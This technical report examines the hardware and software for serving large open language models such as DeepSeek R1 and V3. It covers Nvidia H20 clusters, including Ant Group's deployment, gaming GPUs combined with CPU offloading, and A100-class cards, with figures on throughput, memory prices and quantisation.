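The weights leave only about 12 GB free on each H20. *BOOST* (2026) puts R1's KV cache at 1 GB for a user with 32,000 tokens of context, so the cards' combined free memory could hold the caches of dozens of such users if each cache were stored only once. But when operators split every layer across all the cards (tensor parallelism), each card has to keep a full copy of DeepSeek's cache. Liu calculates that sixteen H20s arranged this way can hold only about 70 conversations of 8,192 tokens. If each card instead stores the cache for its own share of the users, and the experts are spread over the sixteen cards, the limit rises to about 644.

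*NVIDIA H20 (8x)* (2025), a haimaker.ai benchmark of DeepSeek-V3.1 on a single server, reports 39 tokens a second for a lone user and a peak of 865 in total for 64 simultaneous requests. The peak came with prompts of only 128 tokens. With prompts of 2,048 tokens and answers of up to 512, total output for 64 requests was 311 tokens a second, and users waited 32 seconds on average for the first token. The longer prompts most likely filled the memory available for the cache, since requests were evidently queuing before the server began to answer them.

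Software written for stronger chips can also waste some of the H20's limited arithmetic. Dege, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied R1 on one eight-card server in *FlashMLA-ETAP*. Each card handles 16 of the model's 128 attention heads, but the chip's matrix instruction works on blocks of at least 64 rows, so three quarters of each block was padding. They transposed the calculation so that the long list of earlier tokens filled the rows. This made attention 2.78 times as fast with 16 users and a context of 64,000 tokens. The whole model speeds up less, because attention took only about 30 percent of the decoding time in their example with 16,000 tokens.

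### Ant Group's deployment

The most detailed account of the H20 in commercial use comes from Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment service Alipay. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes how Ant Group's engineers served DeepSeek-R1 on the 96 GB H20.

Ant's engineers ran prefill on single eight-card servers, splitting every layer across the cards. They ran decode on pairs of servers, spreading the experts over sixteen cards. DeepSeek used much larger groups of H800s, 32 for prefill and 144 for decode. Ant's engineers found that spreading prefill over several servers could delay the first token too long, and that single servers were easier to add or remove as demand changed. In decode, a failed card also interrupted fewer users when the group was small.

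The H20's links also favored small groups. Within a server, its cards exchange data at 900 GB a second, compared with 400 for the H800, but Ant's H20 servers had half the network capacity of a typical H800 server. In a 16-card group, about half the traffic between experts stayed inside a server, compared with a quarter in a 32-card group. At 8 users per card, the 32-card group was slightly faster (293 tokens a second per card against 278) because each card had fewer experts to read. At 32 users per card, the network slowed it to 585 tokens a second per card, while the 16-card group reached 675.

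Ant's team also rewrote much of the software for decode:

- They ran attention in 8 bits instead of 16, which made the attention step about 70 percent faster and raised total throughput by 16.9 percent at 56 users per card.
- They swapped the two matrices in the experts' multiplications so that small batches wasted less of each 64-row block. This added about 8 percent with two or four users per card, but only about 2 percent with large batches.
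- They overlapped communication with calculation inside a single batch, which added 8 to 10 percent at 20 to 56 users per card. DeepSeek overlaps two half-batches instead, but on the H20 that method helped only at batch sizes too large to meet Ant's speed targets.
- They placed experts that the model often uses together on the same server, for a further 5 percent.

Prefill also used 8-bit attention, and the server switched between two ways of calculating attention depending on the length of the text.

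With inputs of 4,096 tokens, each eight-card server processed 16,500 input tokens a second in prefill or generated 5,700 output tokens a second in decode. Ant offers three service levels, which differ mainly in how many users share a card. The speeds per user below are the card's output divided by the number of users sharing it.

| Service level | First token within | Each later token within | Users per card | Output per card (tokens/s) | Output per user (tokens/s) |
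|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 s | 70 ms | 48 | 714 | 15 |
| Pro | 1.5 s | 50 ms | 32 | 675 | 21 |
| Max | 1 s | 30 ms | 12 | 423 | 35 |

The Pro level offers about the same speed per user as DeepSeek's public service did in early 2025. DeepSeek got 1,850 tokens a second from each decoding H800, and an H20 produced 36 percent as many. The comparison is rough because Ant ran a benchmark and DeepSeek measured live traffic. Ant also had several more months of software improvements, so the gap between the chips themselves may be larger.

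The H20 did better in prefill than its arithmetic speed would suggest. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) puts DeepSeek's prefill rate at 4,026 tokens a second per H800, excluding cached tokens. Ant's H20s each processed about 2,060, roughly half as many, with 15 percent of the H800's arithmetic speed. The H20s came closer to their peak speed because a weaker chip is easier to keep busy. Counting only the operations for the parameters, they ran at about 52 percent of their peak and the H800s at 15 percent.

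Ant's experiments with guessing tokens ahead show when arithmetic, rather than memory reads, limits decode. Checking more guesses takes more arithmetic but hardly any more memory reads. With one user per card, guessing further ahead raised the speed from 43 to 52 tokens a second, but with 32 users per card, it lowered throughput from 675 to 554. Liu's figures also imply that, for a layout like Ant's and a context of 8,192 tokens, arithmetic takes longer than memory reads once sixteen cards serve more than about 390 users, which is fewer than the 512 at Ant's Pro level.

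### Is the H20 20 percent faster than the H100?

The claim goes back to *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, an article the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November 2023, before the H20 entered mass production. In it, Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was "over 20% faster" than the H100 at running language models. That figure is close to the ratio of the two chips' memory bandwidths (4.0 ÷ 3.35 = 1.19), so it probably describes decode at a batch size where memory bandwidth is the only limit.

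The introduction to the article gives the figure without a batch size or context length. According to Somala, the H20 generates 20 percent more tokens a second at peak, with 25 percent less delay between tokens, "at low batch sizes". In an April 2025 report arguing for an end to H20 exports, IFP left out the batch-size condition and said the H20 was 20 percent faster at inference in general, citing Patel and colleagues.

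A post on besthub.dev reports a smaller advantage from a direct comparison, in which a single H20 was 1.1 times as fast as an H100 on Llama2-13B, an older dense model, with 16 users and 16-bit weights. The H20 took longer to produce the first token but less time for each one after it. This is weak evidence because the post doesn't say who ran the tests.

The H20's bandwidth advantage over the H100 helps little when a large model is split across many cards, even with only one user. In Liu's calculation for a single user on sixteen H20s, reading the weights takes 0.6 of the 4.9 milliseconds needed per token. Most of the rest is spent on 122 rounds of communication between the cards, at 33 microseconds each. With the H100's bandwidth, reading would take about 0.7 milliseconds, so the H20's faster memory makes it only 2 or 3 percent faster overall. Measurements on other models also show that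 chips rarely use all their bandwidth at small batches, which limits the benefit of having more. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) found that an H100 serving one user achieved 27 percent of its peak bandwidth on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

The claim fails at large batches, where H20s are slower, as the comparison between Ant's H20s and DeepSeek's H800s shows. H20s can also be slower for one user with a long prompt. If H100s generate 50 tokens a second and H20s generate 60, as the claim implies, the H20s save 3.3 milliseconds per token. With an 8,192-token prompt, their first token arrives 218 milliseconds later, by Liu's figures, and they catch up after about 65 tokens, or a few sentences. With a 140,000-token prompt, which is typical of coding agents, their first token would arrive roughly 19 seconds later, and they would need nearly 6,000 tokens to catch up. The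 19-second estimate assumes V3's ordinary attention and sixteen chips of each kind running at half their peak speed.

However, most of each request from a coding agent repeats the conversation so far. SemiAnalysis built a benchmark from recorded coding sessions with a median input of 140,000 tokens and calculated that a server could take up to 99.2 percent of a typical input from its cache, leaving only about a thousand tokens to prefill. An H20 can therefore serve a coding agent reasonably well if the operator has somewhere to keep the cache between requests, but it will be slow whenever a user opens a large new document or codebase.

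### Cost and power

In April 2025, IFP put the average price of an H20 at roughly $12,000. At Ant's and DeepSeek's decode rates, H800s are the better buy unless they cost more than about $33,000 each. This comparison leaves out servers, buildings and electricity, which all count against the H20 because an operator needs more of them. The comparison is different for someone who needs only one copy of R1, because eight H20s can replace sixteen H100s.

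The haimaker.ai test lists a power limit of 500 watts per H20, and *NVIDIA H100 80GB HBM3 (8x)*, from the same site, lists 700 watts per H100. If the H800 had the same limit as the H100 and all the cards constantly ran at their limits, Ant's H20s would use 0.74 joules per output token in decode and DeepSeek's H800s would use 0.38. Both figures are upper estimates because chips draw less than their limit while they wait for data from memory.

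At low loads, less arithmetic capacity can be an advantage. Arithmetic units draw power even when idle, so *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) argues that in decode, a watt used for memory bandwidth yields more tokens than a watt used for arithmetic. But the number of simultaneous requests affects energy per token far more than the choice between these chips. The eight H20s in the haimaker.ai test used about 41 joules per output token with one request at a time and 3.3 with 64 at once.

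### The larger models of 2026

None of the H20 tests described above used a model released in 2026, so the chip's performance on the newest models has to be estimated, starting with whether they fit in memory. *You don't need long context* (2026) needed sixteen H100s each for GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6, two open models released this year, to hold the weights and a cache for the longest context tested. *The GPU Needs an Operating System* describes running Kimi-K2-Thinking, a 554 GB model in 4 bits, on eight workstation cards with 96 GB each, the same total memory as eight H20s.

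Amazon's Ergo takes 626 GB at 4 bits, so it would fit on one H20 server and leave about 140 GB for the cache. DeepSeek V4 Pro, at about 800 GB, would need two servers. Kimi K3 takes at least 1,400 GB. Two servers have 1,536 GB in total, which would leave little for the cache, so three is a more realistic minimum. K3 also needs nearly three times as much arithmetic per token as V3, which makes prefill on an H20 even slower.

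DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash suits the H20 much better than V3 does. Its 276 GB of 4-bit weights fit on four cards with more than 100 GB to spare, and the cache for a thousand conversations of 10,000 tokens each would take up only about 9 GB. It uses 8 billion parameters to read a prompt, compared with V3's 37 billion, so prefill takes less than a quarter as much arithmetic, not counting attention. A change in model design can make up for much of what the chip lost to export rules.

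### What the H20 is enough for

An H20 server is more than enough for one user. With V3.1, haimaker.ai measured 39 tokens a second, almost four times the minimum of ten, and the first token arrived within about a quarter of a second even for 2,048-token prompts. The obstacle is price, since the eight cards alone cost about $96,000.

For an organization, one server is enough only if few people use it at once. In the same test, 16 simultaneous users sent 2,048-token prompts and received answers of up to 512 tokens. Each user waited an average of 1.2 seconds for the first token, then got about 16 tokens a second. With 32 users, the average wait grew to ten seconds. Ant runs two prefill servers for each pair of decode servers, or 32 cards in all. At its Pro level, such a group can serve 512 users at 21 tokens a second each. Liu, who works at the insurer Taikang, describes a production cluster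 of 16 H20s that serves V3.2. A few H20 servers can therefore meet an organization's needs, unless its users constantly submit long new documents.

H20s can also support a mass service, and Ant already operates H20 clusters on a very large scale. DeepSeek's service generated 168 billion tokens in a day and processed the accompanying input with an average of about 1,800 H800s. At Ant's benchmark speeds, the same work would occupy about 4,400 H20s around the clock, with about 2,900 generating tokens and 1,500 processing the input that wasn't already cached. That is about 2.4 times as many chips, and at the cards' power limits they would use about 1.7 times as much electricity.

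## Can gaming graphics cards serve large open models?

A gaming card can help serve a 671-billion-parameter model to one person at 20 to 28 tokens a second, but only in a server with several hundred gigabytes of ordinary memory. The card computes attention, and the server's CPUs compute most of the experts. When about four people share the machine, each user's speed falls below ten tokens a second. The approach was fairly cheap in early 2025, but memory prices have since risen several-fold.

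### Filling a rig with cards

The RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory and the RTX 5090 has 32 GB. By the simple rule, DeepSeek-V3's 336 GB of 4-bit weights would need fourteen 4090s or eleven 5090s. Real files are larger. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) lists R1 at 404 GB in the Q4_K_M format, which would take seventeen 4090s or thirteen 5090s and leave almost no memory for the KV cache. At 450 watts each, seventeen 4090s can draw 7.7 kilowatts.

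The cards also have no fast link to each other. They exchange data over PCIe, the computer's general-purpose expansion bus, which carries 32 GB a second in version 4.0 and about twice that in 5.0. H20s in the same server exchange data at 900 GB a second. Many gaming rigs can't send data directly from card to card, so it has to pass through the computer's main memory.

How much this matters depends on how the owner divides the model among the cards. If each card keeps a few whole layers, only about 14 KB per token passes from one card to the next, which PCIe handles easily. But the cards then work in turn, so a single user gets only one card's memory bandwidth at a time. With 4-bit weights, that limits V3 to 54 tokens a second on 4090s and 97 on 5090s.

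If the cards split every layer instead, they can all read weights at once, but they must then exchange data 122 times for each pass through V3. With an 8,192-token prompt, each card must receive at least 117 MB per exchange, so the exchanges take at least 0.45 seconds over PCIe 4.0. Sixteen H20s need only about 0.26 seconds for all the arithmetic on the same prompt.

Wang and colleagues found that adding a second 5090 cut the time per layer by only 21 percent on a 20,000-token prompt, because sending tokens to their experts and collecting the results took 31 percent of the time. They then gave each card a copy of every token and had it return one partial sum per token instead of a separate result from each expert. This halved the traffic between experts and cut the time per layer by another 18 percent.

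### Keeping the experts in main memory

CPU offloading needs far fewer cards because most of the model stays in the computer's main memory. The system can either copy weights to the graphics card as they are needed or have the CPU do that part of the calculation.

For each token, V3 uses about 20 billion parameters from its routed experts, or roughly 10 GB in 4 bits. Copying them to the graphics card over PCIe 4.0 would take about a third of a second, which would limit the model to three tokens a second. It is much faster to do the calculation on the CPUs, because the weights are already in their memory. A server with two Intel Xeon processors can read that memory at about 440 GB a second, so it can read the same weights in 23 milliseconds.

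KTransformers, an open-source program from Tsinghua University and the company Approaching.AI, works this way. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *KTransformers*, describe how it divides V3. The 17 billion parameters that every token uses, mainly attention and the shared experts, go on the graphics card. The other 654 billion, all in routed experts, stay in main memory. In 4 bits the card's share takes about 9 GB, so even a 16 GB card can hold it. In each MoE layer:

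1. The graphics card computes attention, and the router picks the token's eight experts.
2. The card sends the token's intermediate values to the CPU (kilobytes, where the weights would be gigabytes) and starts on the shared expert.
3. The CPU cores multiply those values by the matrices of the eight chosen experts.
4. The card adds the two sets of results and moves on to the next layer.

KTransformers uses different CPU instructions for prefill and decode. In prefill, each expert receives many tokens, so arithmetic is the bottleneck, and KTransformers uses Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), which multiply small blocks of a matrix at once. Chen and colleagues rearranged the weights in memory to match those blocks and reached 21.3 trillion operations a second on one Xeon, about four times the speed of standard PyTorch. In decode, an expert usually receives a single token, which would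 leave most of each block empty. KTransformers then switches to the simpler AVX-512 instructions, which are faster when an expert has four tokens or fewer.

A processor in a two-socket server reads its own memory at 220 GB a second but the other processor's at only 125. KTransformers splits each expert between the two processors so that each mostly reads its own memory, which made decode up to 1.63 times as fast. It also saves time on the graphics card by recording the card's whole sequence of steps once and replaying it. Fiddler, an earlier offloading program, launched more than 7,000 steps separately for every token, and the launch delays took up 73 percent of the card's time.

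Even so, the CPU was busy only 74 percent of the time and the card 28 percent, because each kept waiting for the other. Chen and colleagues reduced the waiting with a method called Expert Deferral. Once the CPU finishes the experts that the router ranked highest, the card starts on the next layer's attention. The remaining experts' results are added one layer late. With 16-bit weights, deferring three of the eight experts made decode 33 percent faster. Deferral slightly changes the model's calculation, so its answers can differ.

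### Why a dense model would be too slow

With a dense model of V3's size, the computer would have to read all 336 GB of 4-bit weights for every token, about 33 times as much as V3 needs from main memory. At 440 GB a second, that allows at most 1.3 tokens a second. Putting 24 GB of the weights on a graphics card would reduce this reading by only 7 percent. Prefill would also be slower, because each prompt token would take about 18 times as much arithmetic as in V3.

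V3's advantage shrinks with long prompts or several users, whose tokens draw on many more experts.

### Speed for one user

KTransformers first ran V3 and R1 in February 2025. According to its documentation, it needed a 24 GB graphics card and 382 GB of main memory, and a few days later it reached up to 16 tokens a second.

Wang and colleagues built a faster system in 2026. Their machine has two AMD EPYC 9355 processors, one or two RTX 5090s and 1.15 TB of memory in 24 channels, with a theoretical bandwidth of 1,228 GB a second. CPUs don't directly support R1's 8-bit weights, so the team wrote its own CPU code that runs the model in the format DeepSeek released.

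| Program | Processors | Weights | Decode (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTransformers | two Xeon 8452Y | 4-bit V3 | about 16 |
| ik_llama.cpp | two EPYC 9355 | 4-bit R1 | 14 |
| KTransformers | two EPYC 9355 | 4-bit R1 | 22 |
| Wang and colleagues' system | two EPYC 9355 | 4-bit R1 | 28 |
| Wang and colleagues' system | two EPYC 9355 | 8-bit R1 | 21.5 |
| Wang and colleagues' system | two EPYC 9355 | 8-bit Kimi K2 (1 trillion parameters) | 22.4 |

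The developers took these measurements themselves, and some of Wang's co-authors work for a chip company, Xingyun Integrated Circuits. The figures are still plausible, because at 8-bit precision the CPUs would have to read an average of about 440 GB a second to produce 21.5 tokens a second, well within what the machine can do.

Speed depends on more than memory bandwidth. The EPYC machine has nearly three times the bandwidth of the Xeon server, but KTransformers ran only about 40 percent faster on it. Halving the size of the weights made Wang's system only 30 percent faster, partly because attention on the graphics card takes more than 40 percent of each layer's time.

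An ordinary gaming PC usually has two memory channels, which would give it about a twelfth of the EPYC machine's bandwidth, and few desktop boards accept 404 GB of memory. It also lacks AMX, which Intel largely reserves for server processors, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Tensor Scheduling for Hybrid CPU-GPU LLM Inference on Consumer Devices*. Their program decides whether to keep each weight matrix on the graphics card based on how much time that saves per byte. It generates text up to 3.29 times as fast as llama.cpp, a popular program for running models at home.

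Running other programs on the computer can slow offloading badly. Zhong, Wang and Chen (2026), in *APTO*, ran a 30-billion-parameter model with KTransformers while the PC was busy with a CPU-heavy job such as compiling software. Each token took 3.64 times as long. This matters for coding agents, which run compilers and tests between requests to the model. In APTO, the CPU and the graphics card take experts from opposite ends of a shared queue, so the card does more when the CPU is busy. With APTO, coding agents ran about twice as fast on average as with earlier programs.

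### Long prompts

Prefill was the weakest part of the original KTransformers. It reached about 500 tokens a second on short prompts and took about 20 seconds to read 8,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues estimate that 32,000 tokens would take about 100 seconds.

They solved much of this by copying the experts to the graphics card. In a long prompt, each expert handles hundreds of tokens, so one copy serves them all, whereas copying an expert for a single token isn't worthwhile. Their system loads the next experts over PCIe while the card works on the current ones, then overwrites the finished ones. One 5090 processes up to 1,200 tokens a second, and two process about 1,800. Within 30 seconds, one card can process a 32,000-token prompt and two can process a 45,000-token prompt.

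The drawback is a fixed delay of at least ten seconds, however short the prompt is, because the routed experts take up about 654 GB in 8 bits and have to cross a PCIe 5.0 link. Wang's system therefore processes prompts of up to 4,000 tokens on the CPU.

At peak prefill speed, a 140,000-token coding prompt would take about two minutes to process on one 5090 and 80 seconds on two. The actual times would probably be longer, because attention requires so much computation at this length. An agent that keeps its cache between requests avoids most of this wait. Long contexts also slow decode. Wang's system generated 19 tokens a second from the 4-bit model with 128,000 tokens of context, compared with 28 at short lengths.

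### Several users at once

When two people use an offloading server, their tokens mostly need different experts, so the CPUs read nearly twice as much data. In KTransformers, a second user cut each person's speed from 22.7 to 13.6 tokens a second. Wang's system alternates between users, so the CPUs compute one user's experts while the graphics card computes the other's attention. With this system, two users each got 16.8 tokens a second from the 8-bit model.

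Beyond that, there is little throughput left to gain. The CPUs take about 450 microseconds per layer to compute one user's experts, or 26 milliseconds for all 58 MoE layers, which limits the total to about 38 tokens a second. The measured total was 33.6 tokens a second with two users and about 35 with six. Four users would therefore get about 8.5 tokens a second each, and six users would get less than 6 each.

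Prefill for one user can also delay other users' answers. KTransformers alternates between reading a piece of the new prompt and writing the next token, which made tokens take up to 2.45 times as long in Wang's tests. With two cards, Wang's system can use one for prefill and the other for decode. Tokens then took at most 1.54 times as long, and the first token for the new prompt arrived up to 18 percent later.

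More graphics memory helps several simultaneous users much more than it helps one. LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025) reports a test of 4-bit V3 on a server with two Xeons and up to eight Nvidia L20s. Going from one card to eight increased speed by only 26 percent with one user, but by 264 percent with eight users, because more of the experts fitted on the cards. Each of the eight users got nearly 20 tokens a second. The prompts averaged just 128 tokens.

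In a second test, the same kind of server handled 1,000 real conversations, up to 40 at a time. It generated 88 tokens a second in total, and the median wait between tokens was 0.3 seconds, so a typical user got about three tokens a second. LMSYS calls this smooth enough for interactive use, but it is slower than most people read. The L20 is a data-centre card with 48 GB of memory, although the post describes it as consumer-grade. Eight 5090s would have a third less memory than eight L20s.

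Better scheduling can help a little. *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (Lv, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that copies an expert to the card only if enough tokens need it to justify the transfer. In a test on a 35-billion-parameter model with 16 requests in a batch, running every expert missing from the card on the CPU took 3.28 milliseconds per layer. Copying the four busiest to the card cut this to 2.66, but copying twelve raised it to 4.22 because the card spent too long waiting for transfers. Across three models, the full system generated text about 31 percent faster on average than the best existing program.

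### The price of memory

Offloading looked cheap because main memory cost little. Wang and colleagues assume about $3 per GB, which would put the 1.15 TB in their machine at less than $3,500. That price is out of date. Protasov (2026) writes in *Refurbished DDR4 Server Memory* that a 64 GB DDR5 server memory module cost about $255 under supply contracts in the third quarter of 2025 and later passed $900.

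Small buyers pay even more. GMT8 Press' *CFM releases the latest server DDR5 memory prices* (2026) puts the February spot price of a 64GB module at $2,200 to $2,500, or $34 to $39 per GB. In Britain, MagicPrices' *Compare Micron 64GB DDR5-5600 RDIMM 2Rx4 CL46 prices UK* lists that Micron module at £2,213 in late March 2026 and £2,746 in early June.

| What the memory has to hold | Memory | Cost at $3 per GB | Cost at February 2026 spot prices |
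|---|---|---|---|
| R1 in 4 bits | 512 GB (8 modules) | $1,500 | $17,600–20,000 |
| R1 in 8 bits | 768 GB (12 modules) | $2,300 | $26,400–30,000 |
| The memory in Wang and colleagues' machine | 1,152 GB | $3,500 | $39,600–45,000 |

Prices have kept rising since February. The third quarter's increase came mainly from North American cloud companies' extra orders for server memory, according to UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*, which cites the market researcher TrendForce. TrendForce expected contract prices for conventional memory to rise another 10 to 15 percent in the fourth quarter, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). TrendForce forecasts slower increases through 2027 but no fall, according to EconoTimes's *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

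The rest of the server is expensive too. PCSP (2026), a company that sells used servers, found that Dell's website was charging $23,299 in August for a new server with one Xeon Gold 6430 and a single 64 GB memory module. Offloading V3 would take at least seven more modules and preferably a second processor. The roughly $10,000 machine that DeepSeek's engineers mentioned in 2025 would cost far more to build from new parts today.

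Used parts cost less. PCSP offers an older Dell R640 with two 20-core Xeons and 512 GB of DDR4 memory for $2,787. The memory can hold R1 in 4 bits, but the server has only a little over a fifth of the EPYC machine's bandwidth. Wang and colleagues expect decode speed to fall roughly in line with bandwidth, which suggests about six tokens a second. The R640's case is also too flat for a large gaming card, so a buyer would need a taller server of the same age.

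### What low-bit weights do to quality

The accuracy lost by using 4-bit weights depends on the model. The *KTransformers* documentation warns that its fastest 4-bit format can cause a "huge accuracy drop" on some models and gives Qwen3-30B-A3B as an example. That is a small model, so the warning is weak evidence about V3.

Chen and colleagues tested a 4-bit V3 on several benchmarks to measure the effect of Expert Deferral, not of quantisation. Deferring six of the eight experts lowered its average score on LiveBench, a broad set of tests, by 0.5 percent, while dropping the same six altogether lowered it by 13.3 percent. The project's documentation, however, recommends deferring only one to four experts and warns of noticeable accuracy loss at five to seven, so users who want to protect quality may have to accept a lower speed than the paper reports.

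The question doesn't arise for Wang's system, which runs the original 8-bit weights. On this system, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 91.0 on the MMLU-Redux knowledge test, compared with DeepSeek's published 91.8, and 83.4 on the harder MMLU-Pro, compared with 83.7. Wang and colleagues think small differences in settings explain the gaps. R1 needs about 267 GB more memory in 8 bits than in Q4_K_M, and the extra memory would cost roughly $9,000 to $10,000 at February's spot prices.

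Users of models trained for 4-bit weights, such as Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K3, lose nothing further by running them as released.

Formats below 4 bits are riskier. KTransformers can load versions of R1 that average 2.51 or 1.58 bits per parameter, which would take about 211 or 133 GB. The smaller could fit on six 4090s or in the main memory of a well-equipped desktop PC. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model's experts tolerated 2-bit storage better than its other parts did, but that doesn't establish how well a 1.58-bit R1 reasons or writes code. DeepSeek's test results for R1 may not apply to either version.

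### The models of 2026

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash should suit these machines better than V3. Nine 5090s or twelve 4090s could hold its 4-bit weights, and it reads about 8 GB for each token it generates, compared with 18.5 GB for V3. Kimi K3 is much harder to fit. Enough main memory to hold its 1,400 GB would cost about $48,000 to $55,000 at February's spot prices. Its attention weights alone take 72 GB as released, more than two 5090s can hold, so the usual division between card and CPU would need at least three cards.

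### From one user to a mass service

A gaming card in a large server can serve a large open model to one user. Wang's system generates more than 20 tokens a second from the unaltered R1, twice the minimum of ten, and handles prompts of 32,000 tokens with a tolerable wait. Even at current memory prices, such a machine probably costs less than eight H20s did in 2025, which was about $96,000. An ordinary gaming PC can run smaller open models well, but it can run a model of this size only if the user accepts very low-bit weights.

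An organization with dozens of users would need many of these servers, since each one serves only about three people at ten tokens a second. The L20 test suggests that adding graphics cards until most of the experts fit on them could raise that to eight or more, but the owner would have to pay for a rack of cards as well as the memory.

Offloading can't support a mass service. DeepSeek's service generated about 1.9 million tokens a second on average in early 2025. Matching that would take more than 55,000 of Wang's machines, each with two server processors and producing 35 tokens a second, and every user would get only about six tokens a second. Large clusters of gaming cards that hold the whole model would do better. If the cards could use PCIe 4.0 at full speed, the limit would be about 43 tokens a second per user, by DeepSeek's method of calculating link limits. But cards in different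 servers would share much slower network connections, and an 8-bit copy of V3 would fill 28 RTX 4090s, leaving no room for users' caches.

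## Are A100-generation cards still good enough for serving?

The A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, can still serve large open models to an organisation, but its owner has to convert most new models before they will run, and some of the newest also need patched software. A mass service would probably need about three times as many A100s as H800s, even with excellent software.

### What the card has and lacks

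Nvidia sold the A100 with 40 or 80 GB of memory. The 80 GB server version reads its memory at 2.0 TB a second and the 40 GB version at 1.6. The cards in an eight-card server exchange data at 600 GB a second, according to Nvidia (2020). The H800's rate is 400 and the H20's is 900. The A800, the version of the A100 for China, has links slowed to 400.

The A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second, about twice the H20's 8-bit speed, but it has half the H20's memory bandwidth. It is therefore better than the H20 at reading prompts and worse at generating text for one user. With V3 in 8 bits, one A100's bandwidth allows at most 55 tokens a second, compared with 108 on an H20.

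The A100's weakness is that its matrix units can't multiply floating-point numbers in formats smaller than 16 bits. They support 16-bit floating-point numbers and 8- or 4-bit integers. Integers are evenly spaced, while floating-point values are closer together near zero, so the same eight bits represent different values in each format. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 in FP8, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in MXFP4. An A100 can store both formats, but software has to convert the numbers before the card can multiply them.

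### Two ways to convert a model

The simplest fix is to expand every weight to 16 bits, but two other routes need fewer cards, as the set-ups in SGLang's *DeepSeek R1* show:

| Format on the A100 | R1's weights | 80 GB cards recommended | Peak arithmetic per card (trillion operations/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit throughout | 1,342 GB | 32 | 312 |
| 8-bit integers for weights and activations | 671 GB | 16 | 624 |
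| 4-bit weights, 16-bit arithmetic | 336 GB | 8 | 312 |

The integer route converts both the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values that the weights multiply. For each column of a weight matrix, the software divides the largest value by 127 to get the column's scale. If the largest weight is 1.27, the scale is 0.01, and a weight of 0.034 becomes the integer 3. The card multiplies and adds the integers, then uses the scales to turn the sums back into ordinary numbers. Outliers reduce accuracy because a single weight of 12.7 in the same column would raise the scale to 0.1, and 0.034 would round to zero.

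Storing weights in 4 bits saves memory and bandwidth but doesn't speed up the arithmetic, because the card expands each block to 16 bits just before multiplying it. Red Hat's *Supported AI accelerator model quantization formats* also lists an 8-bit variant for the A100, which stores FP8 weights and expands them with a set of routines called Marlin.

The number of users largely decides which route is faster. Arithmetic becomes the bottleneck once each expert handles about 38 tokens at a time with 4-bit weights, or about 153 with 8-bit integers. The 8-bit route is therefore better for large batches and long prompts, and the 4-bit route for a few users. Nvidia also rates the A100 at 1,248 trillion 4-bit integer operations per second, but using that mode would require 4-bit activations too, which neither route has.

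Red Hat (2025) measured how much accuracy quantization takes from the smaller models that DeepSeek trained to reason like R1. Models converted to 8-bit integers kept about 99 percent of their original accuracy. Those with 4-bit weights scored slightly lower on AIME (competition mathematics) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), with most of the drop coming from the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Models released in MXFP4 lose nothing when their weights are expanded to 16 bits on an A100, because each 4-bit value, multiplied by its scaling factor, converts exactly into a 16-bit number.

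### Meituan's DeepSeek-R1 on 32 cards

In 2025, the search and recommendation team at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, converted DeepSeek R1's weights to 8-bit integers. The team's *INT8 Quantization and Inference Optimization of DeepSeek R1 Model* describes how it first expanded the FP8 weights to 16 bits, then made two integer versions. One has a scale for each column. The other has a scale for each block of 128 × 128 weights, so an outlier affects only its own block.

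The block version needs more work at run time because the scale changes every 128 terms of a sum. V3's main vectors have 7,168 entries, so the card rescales 56 partial sums where the column version rescales one total. Meituan's *DeepSeek-R1-Channel-INT8* and its counterpart for the block version give these results, all on 80 GB cards:

| Version of R1 | Arrangement | Output (tokens/s) | GSM8K | MMLU |
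|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | one group of 32 | 3,342 | 95.5 | 87.1 |
| 8-bit integers, block scales | two groups of 16 | 4,450 | 95.8 | 87.1 |
| 8-bit integers, column scales | two groups of 16 | 5,036 | 95.6 | 87.2 |

The column version was 50 percent faster than the 16-bit one. Part of the gain may come from the smaller groups, which spread each layer over fewer servers. Meituan reports no loss of accuracy on GSM8K and MMLU, but these tests would hardly reveal a small one. R1 solves nearly all of GSM8K's school-level maths problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. Red Hat's 99 percent is a more cautious estimate, from harder tests on smaller models.

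Meituan's best result works out to 157 tokens a second per card. The eight H20s in the haimaker.ai test peaked at 108 per card, while Ant Group's H20s reached about 340, counting the cards that handled prefill. The loads differed, so these figures don't rank the chips. But Ant's lead over haimaker.ai came from software and layout on the same chip, which suggests that Meituan's A100s could also have run faster.

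### A 2026 model on eight A800s

DeepSeek's V4 models, released in April 2026, are harder to run on old cards. LMSYS (2026) describes a 1.6-trillion-parameter Pro and a 284-billion-parameter Flash, both with 4-bit floating-point experts and a new form of sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731-A100*, by the developer yobo2u, is a version of Flash for A100s and A800s. It keeps the experts in MXFP4 and expands the other weights to 16 bits, for a total of 173 GB. It needs a specific version of SGLang with a custom patch.

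On eight 80 GB A800s, a single user got about 217 tokens a second. Sixteen simultaneous requests produced 1,232 tokens a second in total, or 77 each. The tests covered contexts from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, and all 900 requests succeeded. Much of the speed came from speculative decoding, which guesses tokens ahead. Each pass through the model yielded about four tokens, so the cards completed about 54 passes a second for a single user. With 1,000-token contexts, a pass yielded three tokens, so short prompts would benefit less.

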